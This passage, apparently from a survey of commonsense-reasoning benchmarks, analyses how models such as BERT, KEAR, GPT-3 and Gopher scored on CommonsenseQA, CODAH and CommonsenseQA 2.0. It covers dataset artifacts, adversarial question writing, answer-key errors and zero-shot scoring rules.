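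They also gave BERT the human explanations during the test, and it scored 89.8% on the three-option development questions. The workers had seen the right answer, and 58% of their explanations contained it, so this score does not show what BERT could do with the right facts. Even without the question, BERT scored 84.5% from the explanations and options. People who saw only an explanation and the options picked the right answer about 52% of the time. Some of them may have been careless, but BERT had probably also learned to find the answer from cues in the explanations, such as words repeated from the answer.

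### Extra pre-training on questions made from ConceptNet

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Align, Mask and Select*, tried to teach BERT more everyday facts before fine-tuning. Their program turned ConceptNet and Wikipedia into 16.3 million multiple-choice questions.

1. **Align.** The program takes a triple from ConceptNet, such as (population, AtLocation, city), and finds a Wikipedia sentence that contains both concepts. One such sentence is about Birmingham, the largest city by population in its area.
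2. **Mask.** It hides one of the two concepts, here "city", which becomes the right answer.
3. **Select.** It picks four distractors that ConceptNet links to "population" in the same way, such as "country" and "Petrie dish".

BERT-Large trained on these questions for about three days on 16 graphics processors. After the usual fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, it scored 62.2% on the test, 5.5 points more than without the extra training. The smaller BERT improved by 3.2 points, from 53.0% to 56.2%.

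These questions have the same format as CommonsenseQA's and come from the same graph, so BERT could have gained from practising the format as well as from new facts. Ye and colleagues tried several variants on the smaller BERT to find out what helped:

| Extra pre-training of the smaller BERT | Development accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Predicting the hidden concepts, with no options | 58.8% |
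| Questions made from bare triples, without sentences | 59.1% |
| Full questions with random distractors | 59.4% |
| Full questions with related distractors | 60.8% |

Training BERT to predict the hidden concepts exposed it to the same sentences and links but produced only 0.6 points of the 2.6-point gain. Most of the gain seems to have come from practice in choosing between similar options. However, these differences are small compared with the standard error of about 1.4 points, so the ranking of the variants is uncertain.

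BERT-Large also improved on the Winograd schemas, from 71.4% to 75.5%. Those questions did not come from ConceptNet, so the gain is some evidence of a more general benefit, but it amounts to only 11 of 273 questions.

### Better pre-trained models

Replacing BERT with a newer model helped much more than either of these methods. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compared several pre-trained models on the development questions, each fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA without added knowledge. The last column gives their accuracy on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another.

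| Model | Internal numbers | CommonsenseQA, development | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 73.0% | 82.1% |
| ELECTRA-base | 110 million | 75.0% | 88.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 76.7% | 90.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| ELECTRA-large | 335 million | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 1.5 billion | 83.8% | 91.7% |
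| DeBERTaV3-large | 418 million | 84.6% | 91.8% |

Models of similar size scored very differently, so size was not the main reason for a model's score. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, ELECTRA-base scored 75.0%, while BERT-base, which is about the same size, scored 58.2%. The main difference between them is in pre-training, where BERT learns to fill in hidden words and ELECTRA learns to detect which words another model has replaced. RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-Large and is about the same size, but it trained for longer on more text and scored 15 points higher on the test.

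GPT-3 had over 400 times as many parameters as DeBERTaV3-large and scored almost 12 points lower. It also did worst on MNLI, which suggests a general weakness on fine-tuned tasks of this kind rather than a specific lack of everyday knowledge. One possible reason is that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, while most of the other models use the context on both sides of a word.

The models that did better on MNLI also did better on CommonsenseQA. MNLI sometimes requires everyday knowledge, but it mainly tests whether a model understands how two sentences relate. Better pre-training may therefore have helped models understand the questions, as well as giving them more facts to answer with.

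### How KEAR looks up knowledge

Xu and colleagues built KEAR by giving these models short texts to read with each pair of question and answer option.

1. **It retrieves a triple from ConceptNet.** If the graph links the question's source concept to the option, the program takes that link. Otherwise, it looks at all links that start from the option and takes the one with the highest score:

   score = confidence × N / N_r

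The confidence comes from ConceptNet, N is the number of links that start from the option, and N_r is the number of those with the same relation. Suppose an option has ten links, eight of them RelatedTo and one Causes. If each link has a confidence of 1, the Causes link scores 10 and each RelatedTo link scores 1.25, so the rarer and usually more informative relation ranks higher.
2. **It retrieves definitions**, taking the first one in Wiktionary for the source concept and for the option.
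3. **It retrieves the ten most similar training questions** with their right answers, using a standard search method that ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight. The questions come from CommonsenseQA alone or from a pool of up to 17 datasets, which includes CODAH, SWAG and HellaSwag.
4. **It adds all of this to the question and the option**, and the model scores the option as usual.

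One question asks what treat a dog will enjoy, with the options "salad", "petted", "affection", "bone" and "lots of attention". KEAR retrieved a training question that asks what dogs like to eat, along with its answer, "bones", so a model needs almost no knowledge of dogs to choose "bone".

The next table shows what each source contributed on the development questions. ELECTRA-large starts at 82.1% here because Xu and colleagues trained it with an additional technique.

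| Added text | ELECTRA-large | DeBERTa-xxlarge | DeBERTaV3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| ConceptNet triple | 85.2% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Definitions | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Solved questions | 84.0% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| All three | 88.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

Definitions helped the two DeBERTa models very little, probably because such models already represent the meanings of common words. The triples and the solved questions each added two to three points to the models' scores.

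The solved questions may have helped in a way that has little to do with everyday facts. In each of CommonsenseQA's groups of three questions, each answer is right only once. If KEAR retrieves the question about the waterfall while answering the one about the bridge, it can treat "waterfall" as probably wrong. KEAR could have learned this pattern in training, because the program removes a question from its own search results but not the other two in its group. Xu and colleagues report no test of this inference. Nearly the whole gain came from retrieving CommonsenseQA's own training questions. With DeBERTaV3-large, retrieving from them alone gave 87.0%, and adding the other 16 datasets gave 87.1%.

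The split by source concept would help test where KEAR's gain from solved questions comes from, since it keeps all the questions about a concept, such as rivers, on the same side. If the gain shrank on that split, at least part of it had come from other questions about the same concept.

### Which distractors a graph lookup could remove

The organizers' objection to systems that use ConceptNet applies to KEAR. The distractor a worker made up, such as "mountain" in the question about the river, may be the only option that ConceptNet doesn't link to the source concept.

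KEAR's first step shows this difference, because an option linked to the source concept gets a triple that starts with that concept, while an option without a link gets a triple about something else. In the question about the dog, the graph lists "petted", "affection", "bone" and "lots of attention" as things a dog desires, but not "salad". Xu and colleagues present this as helping the model reason that dogs don't want salad. But a model could reject "salad" just because it is the only option without a link, which would work even if the words meant nothing.

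This rough estimate of how much this could raise scores is inferred from how the set was built, not taken from a published result. DeBERTaV3-large got 15.4% of the development questions wrong without added text. If its errors were spread evenly over the four distractors, it chose the made-up one in about 3.9% of questions. With that option removed, it would gain about one point if it guessed among the remaining four, or about 3.3 points if it did as well as on other questions. The actual gain from the triples was 2.1 points, so removing one distractor could explain all of it.

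Two studies of earlier systems fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues examined systems that combine RoBERTa with a graph neural network, a program that passes information along the links of a graph. They replaced the network with a simple count of the links of each type between the concepts in the question and those in the option. The count does not record which concepts are involved, such as "dog" or "salad". It still raised RoBERTa-large's score on their test questions from 68.7% to 73.6%, a slightly larger gain than the best existing graph network gave. The count would also reveal when an option had no link to the source concept.

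Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, scrambled ConceptNet without changing the trained systems. One of their methods gave every link a relation that made little sense, but left the same concepts connected. They could alter the graph extensively with little or no loss of accuracy, so these systems cannot have relied much on what the links mean.

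Still, a graph probably does more than help remove a distractor. A learned version of Wang and colleagues' counter also raised RoBERTa-large from 64.8% to 70.3% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that did not come from ConceptNet. The number of links between two concepts apparently reflects how closely they are related, even when the distractors were not chosen using the graph.

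Looking up a fact isn't necessarily a failure of common sense, and finding and applying the right fact is useful. But CommonsenseQA can't measure this ability in a system that uses the graph the questions were made from. A fairer test would give the system a graph that wasn't used to make the questions, or replace the made-up distractor with another linked concept.

### The claim of human parity

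The title of Xu and colleagues' paper claims "human parity", and Microsoft announced in a December 2021 blog post, *Azure AI milestone*, that KEAR "surpasses human performance". Both claims rest on KEAR's score of 89.4% against the human score of 88.9%, a difference of about six of the 1,140 test questions.

The human score is much too imprecise for this comparison. It is based on only 100 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 95%. KEAR's score has a standard error of 0.9 points. Given both uncertainties, KEAR could be anywhere from about six points worse than people to about seven points better.

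By this standard, DEKCOR, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, reached parity before KEAR. It scored 83.3%, and its 5.6-point gap from the human score was also within the margin of error. The comparison fits such different conclusions that it only weakly supports any of them. The later check by Palta and colleagues, in which majority votes were right on 87.4% of 125 questions, narrows the range somewhat. Pooling the two samples gives a human score of about 88%, plus or minus about four points.

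The KEAR score also came from a vote among models. Xu and colleagues trained 48 models, ranked them by development score and kept the top 39, because that number gave the best result on the development questions. This ensemble scored 93.4% on the development questions and 89.4% on the test. The best single model scored 86.1% on the test, below the human score. But the human score also comes from a vote, and individual workers would probably have scored lower, so the best single model may have done about as well as an individual worker.

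The workers also answered without any training on the task, while KEAR had learned from 9,741 questions, most of them by the same ten writers. Where the intended answer is debatable, as in the question about the valley, KEAR could learn what these writers tended to have in mind. A score above the human one could therefore partly reflect agreement with the answer key rather than better common sense.

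The result supports the claim that KEAR agreed with the answer key about as often as a group of untrained workers did. It had closed nearly all of the 33-point gap that Talmor and colleagues had found three years earlier.

### Synthetic training questions for CODAH

CODAH attracted far less attention than CommonsenseQA, but its scores rose similarly. *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning* (Yang, Malaviya and colleagues, 2020) reported a best score of 84.3%, compared with 67.5% for BERT. Downey, who taught the course whose students wrote CODAH, also worked on the paper.

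Their method has a language model write extra training questions:

1. They fine-tune GPT-2, the successor of GPT-1, on existing questions. One copy learns to write prompts, another right answers and a third distractors.
2. A RoBERTa model, trained on the original questions, decides which option in each new question should count as right.
3. A program selects the most useful questions. One criterion is variety, for which it repeatedly adds the question that brings in the most new words. The other is whether a question would help the model on a set of validation questions.
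4. A new RoBERTa model trains on the selected questions first and on the human-written ones afterwards, so that the better questions have the last word.

Testing directly whether a new question x helps would mean retraining the model for each one. Yang and colleagues therefore estimated the change in validation loss with the formula

change ≈ −(1/N) × ∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇l(x)

where N is the number of training questions, ∇l(x) is the gradient of the loss on the new question, and ∇L_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation questions. H describes how quickly the gradients themselves change. If learning the new question moves the model in a direction that also helps on the validation questions, the estimate is negative and the program keeps the question.

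| Model and training | CODAH test accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.3% |
| With reworded copies of the original questions | 81.8% |
| With random synthetic questions | 83.6% |
| With synthetic questions selected for usefulness | 84.3% |
| With both selection criteria | 84.0% |

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa therefore accounted for nearly 15 of the 17 points between BERT and the best result, and the synthetic questions added at most two. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Chen and colleagues had not published how they divided the questions, so Yang and colleagues had to make their own random division. But this is unlikely to explain much of a 15-point difference. The best score was still 11 points below the human score of 95.3%.

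Synthetic questions raised RoBERTa's test score on CommonsenseQA only from 71.6% to 72.6%, and this gain also seems to come from pre-training. On WinoGrande, questions from a pre-trained GPT-2 raised the score by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 points for questions from a GPT-2 without pre-training. The pre-trained model's questions probably passed on some of what it had learned from general text.

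RoBERTa's accuracy on CODAH was also fairly sensitive to wording. It fell from 82.3% to 74.7% when Yang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms from a dictionary. Some replacements may have changed the meaning or made a sentence odd, and nobody tested people on the altered questions. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop was due to a weakness in RoBERTa and how much to flaws in the altered questions.

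### How much came from pre-training, added knowledge and practice

KEAR's results make it possible to estimate where the improvement on CommonsenseQA came from. The best KEAR model scored 5.1 points lower on the test than on the development questions. If the same gap applies to DeBERTaV3-large without added text, it would have scored about 79.5% on the test. The 32.7 points between BERT-Large and the KEAR ensemble then divide up as follows:

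- About 23 points, or 70%, came from better pre-trained models.
- About 6.6 points, or 20%, came from the retrieved texts.
- The remaining 3.3 points, or 10%, came from letting 39 models vote.

The 20% is an upper limit for added everyday knowledge, since the retrieved texts may also have helped KEAR to eliminate options.

BERT and DeBERTaV3 trained on the same questions, so additional training on the task cannot explain the 70%. Every model in these comparisons was fine-tuned, though, and fine-tuning may still account for a large part of each score. Separating its effect from what the models had already learned requires tests without fine-tuning, which became common with larger language models.

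## How question writers and target models shape the score, 2019–2022

Fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA can teach a model the question writers' habits as well as the task. Ten workers wrote more than 85% of the questions that Talmor and colleagues collected, and the random split puts their questions in both the training and test sets. A model that learns how these workers phrase questions or make up distractors could use those patterns to answer test questions.

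### BERT and the writers of CommonsenseQA

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, first tested whether the smaller version of BERT did better when each question carried a label identifying its writer. The label raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development questions from 53.6% to 55.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the label added 4.2 points (p = 0.02).

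Labeling each question with its writer might add little because BERT may already be able to tell who wrote it. Researchers trained BERT to name the writer, choosing among the five most productive ones and "other". Its F1 score for each of the five was between 0.76 and 0.91. F1 combines how many of a writer's questions the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer, and 1 is perfect. The five writers had recognizable habits, but these don't necessarily help BERT answer the questions. For example, starting every question with a first name would make a writer easy to identify without indicating the right answer.

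Geva and colleagues then trained BERT without one writer's questions, tested it on those questions and compared the result with a random split of the same size. For the five most productive writers, the difference ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 7.7, with an average gain of 1.4. For five groups of minor writers, it ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5. Each of these groups had written less than 1% of the questions, so their results were very noisy.

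On average, then, BERT did about as well on questions by unfamiliar writers as on questions by familiar ones. But the same worker wrote all three questions in each of CommonsenseQA's groups, so leaving out a writer also removes the related training questions that mislead BERT in a random split. The benefit of removing them could hide a real loss from facing unfamiliar writers. BERT-Large had gained almost eight points when questions about the same concept no longer appeared in both the training and test sets.

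In the last experiment, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a writer's questions into the training set and removed other questions to keep its size the same. For each of the five writers, BERT's accuracy on their remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points.

Such a large gain is hard to reconcile with the previous experiment. In a random split, BERT trains on more than 80% of each writer's questions, yet it scored no higher there than on questions by writers absent from its training data. If training on 10% of a writer's questions adds 10 points, training on 80% should add at least as much. The misleading overlap in random splits may explain some of the discrepancy. BERT's accuracy probably depends on whether it has trained on questions by the same writer, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

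For these writers, 10% amounts to between 120 and 190 questions, too few to teach BERT many of the facts that the other questions require. The gain may have come from BERT getting used to a writer's phrasing, which let it apply knowledge it already had. If so, its score on unfamiliar writers was too low to reflect what it knew. But BERT may instead have learned patterns that give away the answer, such as a writer's usual kind of made-up distractor, in which case its score on familiar writers was too high. Testing BERT on each writer's answer choices without the questions would help to separate the two explanations.

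Geva and colleagues recommended using different writers for the training and test questions. This would not remove habits that all the writers share, some of which come from their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 datasets, not including CommonsenseQA. In one of them, about 36% of the examples shown to writers began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the questions they wrote. Models usually scored higher on questions that followed such a pattern, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Parmar and colleagues concluded that the patterns inflate scores, but questions that ask for a name may also be easier.

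### Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong

A target model can affect scores much more than writers' habits do. Suppose that models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that 200 questions defeat both:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Now someone makes A the target model and keeps only the 300 questions that A gets wrong. A scores 0% on the new set. B answers 100 of the 300 correctly and scores 33%, although the two models had the same score on the full set. Even a model that answered only 400 of the original questions correctly would rank above A if it got one of the 300 right.

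In general, B's score on the selected questions is

1 − (questions both models miss) / (questions A misses)

On the selected questions, B would score 70% if its errors were unrelated to A's, and 0% if both models missed exactly the same questions. B's score of 33% therefore measures how much the two models' errors overlap. A's score of 0% gives no information about A, because the selection rule guarantees it.

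Selection also raises the share of bad questions. If 40 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key and both models give the true answer to all 40, those answers count as errors. All 40 questions then end up among the selected 300, and their share rises from 4% to 13%.

Few real datasets keep only the questions that the target model gets wrong. HellaSwag's filter replaced incorrect answer options rather than selecting whole questions, and CODAH kept questions that BERT had answered correctly. Researchers also usually fine-tune the target model again on the new set, which lets it answer some of the questions it had missed.

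### Phang and colleagues' 18 target models

To measure these effects, Phang and colleagues used each of 18 pre-trained models in turn as the target, from very small ones to the largest versions of DeBERTa. They adapted AFLite, which removes questions that simple classifiers answer easily, to filter only the test questions. They applied it to two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and to two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQa. Then they tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

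Filtering with stronger target models produced sets that were harder for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with a large DeBERTa model. Guessing gives about 33%. The two common-sense tests also became harder after filtering, but most models still scored far above chance on them.

Filtering lowered the target model's score more than the scores of other models. Almost every model ranked several places lower when the questions had been filtered with the same pre-trained model, and none ranked higher. The tested copies were fine-tuned separately from the copies used for filtering, so the disadvantage comes at least partly from pre-training.

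The rest of the ranking also changed with the target model, especially on the inference datasets. Some of this was to be expected, because the scores had become so close that a few questions could change a model's rank.

MNLI and SNLI include five people's judgements of each test example. Annotators agreed less on the examples left after filtering, and agreement fell further as the target models got stronger. Some of these examples may be difficult but valid, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, like the 40 bad questions above.

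Phang and colleagues also tested the models on two datasets that people had written to fool a model. One of them, ANLI, has three rounds of inference examples, the first written against BERT-Large and the other two against RoBERTa-large. In the later rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it. A model that knew nothing would score at chance, so RoBERTa-large's lower score must come from how the examples were chosen.

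The other dataset, AdversarialQA, has questions about short texts, with separate parts written against three different models. Stronger target models again led to questions that were harder for models in general. But only two of the 18 models had been targets for these human-written sets, so the evidence of an extra penalty for targets is weaker than it is for filtering.

### The case for adversarial questions

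Adversarial sets are useful because ordinary ones run out of hard questions. In the example with A and B, both models get 600 of the 1,000 questions right, so those questions don't help compare them. As models improve, this share grows, and the comparison depends on the few remaining questions, many of which may be bad. Writers who try to fool a model produce more questions that current models can't answer, so further progress can be measured.

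Such questions also reveal real weaknesses. B was not used to choose the 300 questions, yet its score fell from 70% to 33% because 200 of them were hard for both models. Phang and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale when filtering a set with one model made it harder for nearly all the others. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, so the filtered questions kept some of their value for comparing models.

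Phang and colleagues recommended testing many different models and not judging a set's difficulty by the target model's own score. They did not advise against adversarial sets. A human check is just as important, since low scores mean little if people can't agree on the answers.

### The game behind CommonsenseQA 2.0

Talmor and Berant, two of the CommonsenseQA researchers, later helped build an adversarial successor, *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022). Its items come from a game in which paid players try to fool a model with yes/no questions or true/false statements. The set has 14,343 items, and the chance level is 50%.

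1. The game shows the player a topic from ConceptNet and a phrase such as "is capable of". Given the topic "playing card", one player wrote that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese, which is true.
2. The target model, RoBERTa-large, answers, and the player marks the answer as right or wrong. RoBERTa had already trained on 123,000 yes/no questions, most of them generated from ConceptNet.
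3. The player earns 5 points if the model was wrong, plus 4 for using the phrase and 4 for using the topic. If the model was right, the player gets 3 points.
4. Other players answer the question. Its writer loses 3 points if it turns out to be unusable, or 2 if the final answer differs from the writer's own.

Players received $4.40 for every 300 points, so a question that fooled the model and used both prompts earned about 19 cents, and one that failed to fool it earned about 4 cents. The researchers retrained the model five times during the game so players could not keep using the same trick.

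Fifty-five people wrote more than 85% of the final set, compared with ten for the original CommonsenseQA. The researchers also gave the training questions different topics from the development and test questions. This prevents the kind of overlap that had misled BERT.

Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the researchers kept about a tenth of them. A simple program chose each question's answer by weighting the players' votes by their track records, and rejected questions when its confidence was low. For the questions that passed, its answers matched the experts' answers 92% of the time. The researchers then applied further checks, so the final answer key may be somewhat more accurate.

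The game's rules clearly affected scores. Talmor and colleagues grouped the development questions by the date players wrote them and tested the same fine-tuned models on each group. As RoBERTa, the target model, was retrained, the accuracy of these other models fell from 74% on the early questions to 66% on later ones. Players had evidently found questions that were harder for much larger models too.

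The researchers then began to notify players about rejected questions and introduced the 3-point penalty. The accuracy of their best model, Unicorn-11B, rose again from 66% to almost 70%. Its knowledge had not changed, and the rise apparently occurred because the new incentives made players more cautious.

### First scores on CommonsenseQA 2.0

The table shows accuracy on the test questions, except for the human score, which comes from the development questions. T5 is a language model from Google, and Unicorn is T5 with additional training on several common-sense datasets. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned, but its prompt included five solved examples, which is called a few-shot test.

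| Model | Internal numbers | Fine-tuned on the set | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | 52.9% | 0.06 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | yes | 54.6% | 0.09 |
| Unicorn-Large | 770 million | yes | 54.9% | 0.10 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | yes | 67.8% | 0.36 |
| Unicorn-11B | 11 billion | yes | 70.2% | 0.40 |
| People, majority vote | | no | 94.1% | 0.88 |

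Individual people were right 90.3% of the time. Both human scores may be slightly too high, because the answer key comes largely from other players' votes. If most players share a misconception, the key contains it too, and people who repeat it are marked correct.

Some of the questions also don't test common sense as defined here. The researchers examined 110 questions and found that about a quarter required little-known facts, such as whether Independence is a place in both California and Utah. Unicorn-11B scored 60.8% on the questions that required such facts, and 83.3% when given five Google search results. Most of its errors on these questions came from lacking information that it could look up.

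The researchers also tested whether models were consistent by writing several variants of each of 60 questions, such as whether a bird has three wings, has wings or has only one wing. Unicorn-11B answered 68.8% of all these questions correctly, but it got every variant right in only 18.3% of the sets. GPT-3 did so in 3.3%.

These low figures partly reflect the size of the sets, which average between five and six questions. A model that answers 68.8% of questions correctly, with unrelated errors, would get every question right in about 12% of the sets, so Unicorn-11B was somewhat more consistent than that. By the same calculation, a person who answers 90.3% correctly would get every question right in only about 56% of the sets.

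### What GPT-3's near-chance score meant

Players wrote the questions to fool RoBERTa-large, so GPT-3's score of 52.9% does not result from selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong, unlike BERT's 25.5% during the construction of HellaSwag. With 2,517 test questions, 52.9% is about three standard errors above 50%, so GPT-3 was not purely guessing, but always answering "no" would have scored only about two points lower.

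GPT-3 did better on the development questions, scoring 58.4%. The 5.5-point gap is too large to plausibly be luck. The researchers had tried many prompts, and if they chose the one that worked best on the development questions, that would explain part of the gap.

Early signs suggested that GPT-3's yes/no answers were a poor measure of its knowledge. When the researchers allowed free-form answers, GPT-3 responded "Unknown" to 10% of the questions, and only 61% of its other answers agreed with its earlier yes or no. It answered that water does not get hard when it freezes, because it expands. It also tended to treat song lyrics as fact, agreeing that all the leaves are brown and the sky is gray.

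*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) found that a later version of GPT-3 often gave the same answer to a statement and to its opposite. For example, it agreed both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. A model that does this gets exactly one answer right in each such pair, so it scores 50% on them however much it knows about numbers.

Their method looks for beliefs that the model holds consistently and works out the answer from those:

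1. The program asks GPT-3 to complete an explanation of why a statement is true, and another of why it is false. For the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, one explanation is that it is false because Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*.
2. It then asks GPT-3 whether each explanation E is true, and whether its negation is true. If GPT-3 accepts one and rejects the other, the program keeps the explanation.
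3. If GPT-3 gives the same answer to both, the program asks it to explain the explanation, and discards the branch if this does not help either.
4. The program measures how firmly GPT-3 believes each explanation it has kept:

   belief = (p(true | E) − p(true | not E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not E))

5. A smaller model judges which statements support or contradict each other. A solver then labels every statement true or false in the way that best fits these links and GPT-3's beliefs.

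Suppose GPT-3 gives an explanation an 80% probability of being true. The belief is 0.07 if it gives the negation 70%, but 0.78 if it gives the negation 10%. A standard prompt uses only the 80%, so it treats both cases alike.

| Prompting method, same version of GPT-3 | Development accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.1% |
| Explain, then answer | 59.6% |
| Explain several times and take a vote | 60.8% |
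| Maieutic prompting | 69.5% |

On the test questions, maieutic prompting with GPT-3 scored 68.3%, about two points below the fine-tuned Unicorn-11B. The same GPT-3 model scored near chance when asked direct yes/no questions, so most of its gap with the best fine-tuned model came from relevant knowledge that GPT-3 had but direct questions did not bring out.

The smaller model in step 5 contributed to the result, since it had been trained on MNLI and could spot contradictions. But it only compared statements that GPT-3 had written, so most of the everyday facts probably came from GPT-3. The method still scored about 26 points below humans. Some of that gap may well come from facts that GPT-3 lacked or got wrong, because making its statements consistent doesn't make them true.

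### Later scores on CommonsenseQA 2.0

Newer models do much better without fine-tuning on the set. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,000 of the set's training questions to six open models that write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% |
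| Qwen3-14B | 79% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 78% |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | 70% |
| Magistral-Small | 69% |

Qwen3-8B has about a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3, but its chance-corrected score is 0.62, compared with 0.06 for GPT-3 in the first few-shot test. The comparison is not exact, because these are training questions whose answers have been public for years, and the models may have seen some of them.

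The two lowest scores are also less certain than the others. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out failed responses, such as empty or endlessly repeating ones, which made up almost a fifth of the Phi model's responses. Counting them as wrong would lower its score from 70% to 57%. Magistral-Small may have had trouble with the answer format, since it scored only 14% on a set of school arithmetic problems on which models such as Qwen3-8B scored 97%.

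Errors in the answer key probably hold the top scores down. If 8% of the key is wrong, a model with true accuracy a, whose errors are unrelated to those in the key, will match the key on a fraction 0.92a + 0.08(1 − a) of questions. The second term counts the wrong answers that match a wrong key, as they always do on yes/no questions. QwQ-32B's score of 82% would then imply a true accuracy of about 88%, not far below the 90.3% that individual people scored against the same kind of key.

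## Large language models and faulty answer keys, 2022–2026

The best scores on CommonsenseQA and CODAH up to 2021 came from models fine-tuned on thousands of questions from the same set. Such a score reflects both what a model learned in pre-training and what it learned from other questions by the same writers. Larger language models made it practical to ask the questions without fine-tuning. If a model then answers correctly, its knowledge must have come from something other than fine-tuning, most likely pre-training.

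A model tested zero-shot may have the relevant knowledge but fail to produce it, as GPT-3's near-chance score on CommonsenseQA 2.0 had already shown. A low zero-shot score is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing than a low score after fine-tuning, although a high one is better evidence that the model gained the knowledge in pre-training.

### Gopher's zero-shot scores

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, avoided fine-tuning for this reason. They tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same text. They used four sets of questions: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA (about which of two ways of doing a practical task would work) and Social IQa (about people's feelings and motives). They did not use CommonsenseQA or CODAH.

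A model that has not been fine-tuned has no output layer for scoring options. Instead, the program uses the model's ordinary ability to predict text. It calculates how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and picks the most probable one. For a question x and an option y made up of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

score(y) = (1/n) × Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1))

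Dividing by n keeps long options from losing just because they contain more words. For the answer-only test, the program leaves out x.

| Test | Chance | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, zero-shot | Unicorn-11B, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 93.9% | 95% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 90.1% | 95% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 91.3% | 94% |
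| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 83.2% | 84% |

Gopher kept 59% of its margin over chance on HellaSwag and 76% on PIQA when it wasn't shown the question. BERT had kept even more on SWAG, but only after training on SWAG's endings. Gopher had no such training, so it can't have learned from the test what wrong answers look like. It must have assigned them lower probabilities as pieces of text.

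Li and colleagues treat the score a model gets when shown only the answers as a bias, and recommend reporting how much higher it scores when shown the questions too. This may be too cautious, since rejecting an absurd answer can take common sense. The problem doesn't arise with WinoGrande and Social IQa, because Gopher scored close to chance when shown only their answers. On the full questions, its chance-corrected scores were 0.42 on WinoGrande and 0.25 on Social IQa. Gopher had evidently learned some everyday knowledge in pre-training and could apply it to a new situation, but much less reliably than people.

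Putting 64 solved examples in the prompt raised Gopher's score from 50.2% to 57.5% on Social IQa and from 71.1% to 74.6% on WinoGrande. On the other two tests the gain was one point or less. A model can't learn much about human feelings from 64 examples. Li and colleagues think the examples helped on Social IQa by showing the model what kind of answer to give, because the test's text is less natural. If so, part of the low zero-shot score comes from the unfamiliar format.

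### A forecast based on model size

Li and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy without fine-tuning. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size and extended a straight line. On WinoGrande, accuracy rose by about six points with each tenfold increase in size, so closing the 23-point gap with people would take about four more tenfold increases, to more than 2,000 trillion parameters. For Social IQa, the estimate was over 10^18 parameters, more than three million times the size of Gopher.

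The Social IQa forecast soon proved wrong. In 2024, Palta and colleagues tested Yi 9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters, on 115 Social IQa questions. Its answers matched the answer key 87.0% of the time when the prompt included ten solved examples. Gopher, with about 30 times as many parameters, had scored 55.3% with ten examples. The 2024 sample was small, and Yi may have seen some of the questions in training, but neither is likely to explain a difference of over 30 points.

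The straight line assumed that future models would differ from Gopher only in size. Talmor and colleagues' projection for CommonsenseQA had a similar weakness.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

A zero-shot score also depends on choices unrelated to common sense, such as the rule for comparing options. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and the five tokens of a longer answer 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.

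- **Total probability** favours the short answer, with 10% against about 2%.
- **Average log probability**, the rule in the formula above, favours the long one, with −0.77 against −1.15.
- **Pointwise mutual information** compares an answer's probability with and without the question. If the short answer has a probability of 5% without the question and the long one 0.1%, the question makes the short answer twice as likely and the long one about 22 times as likely. This rule therefore also picks the long answer.

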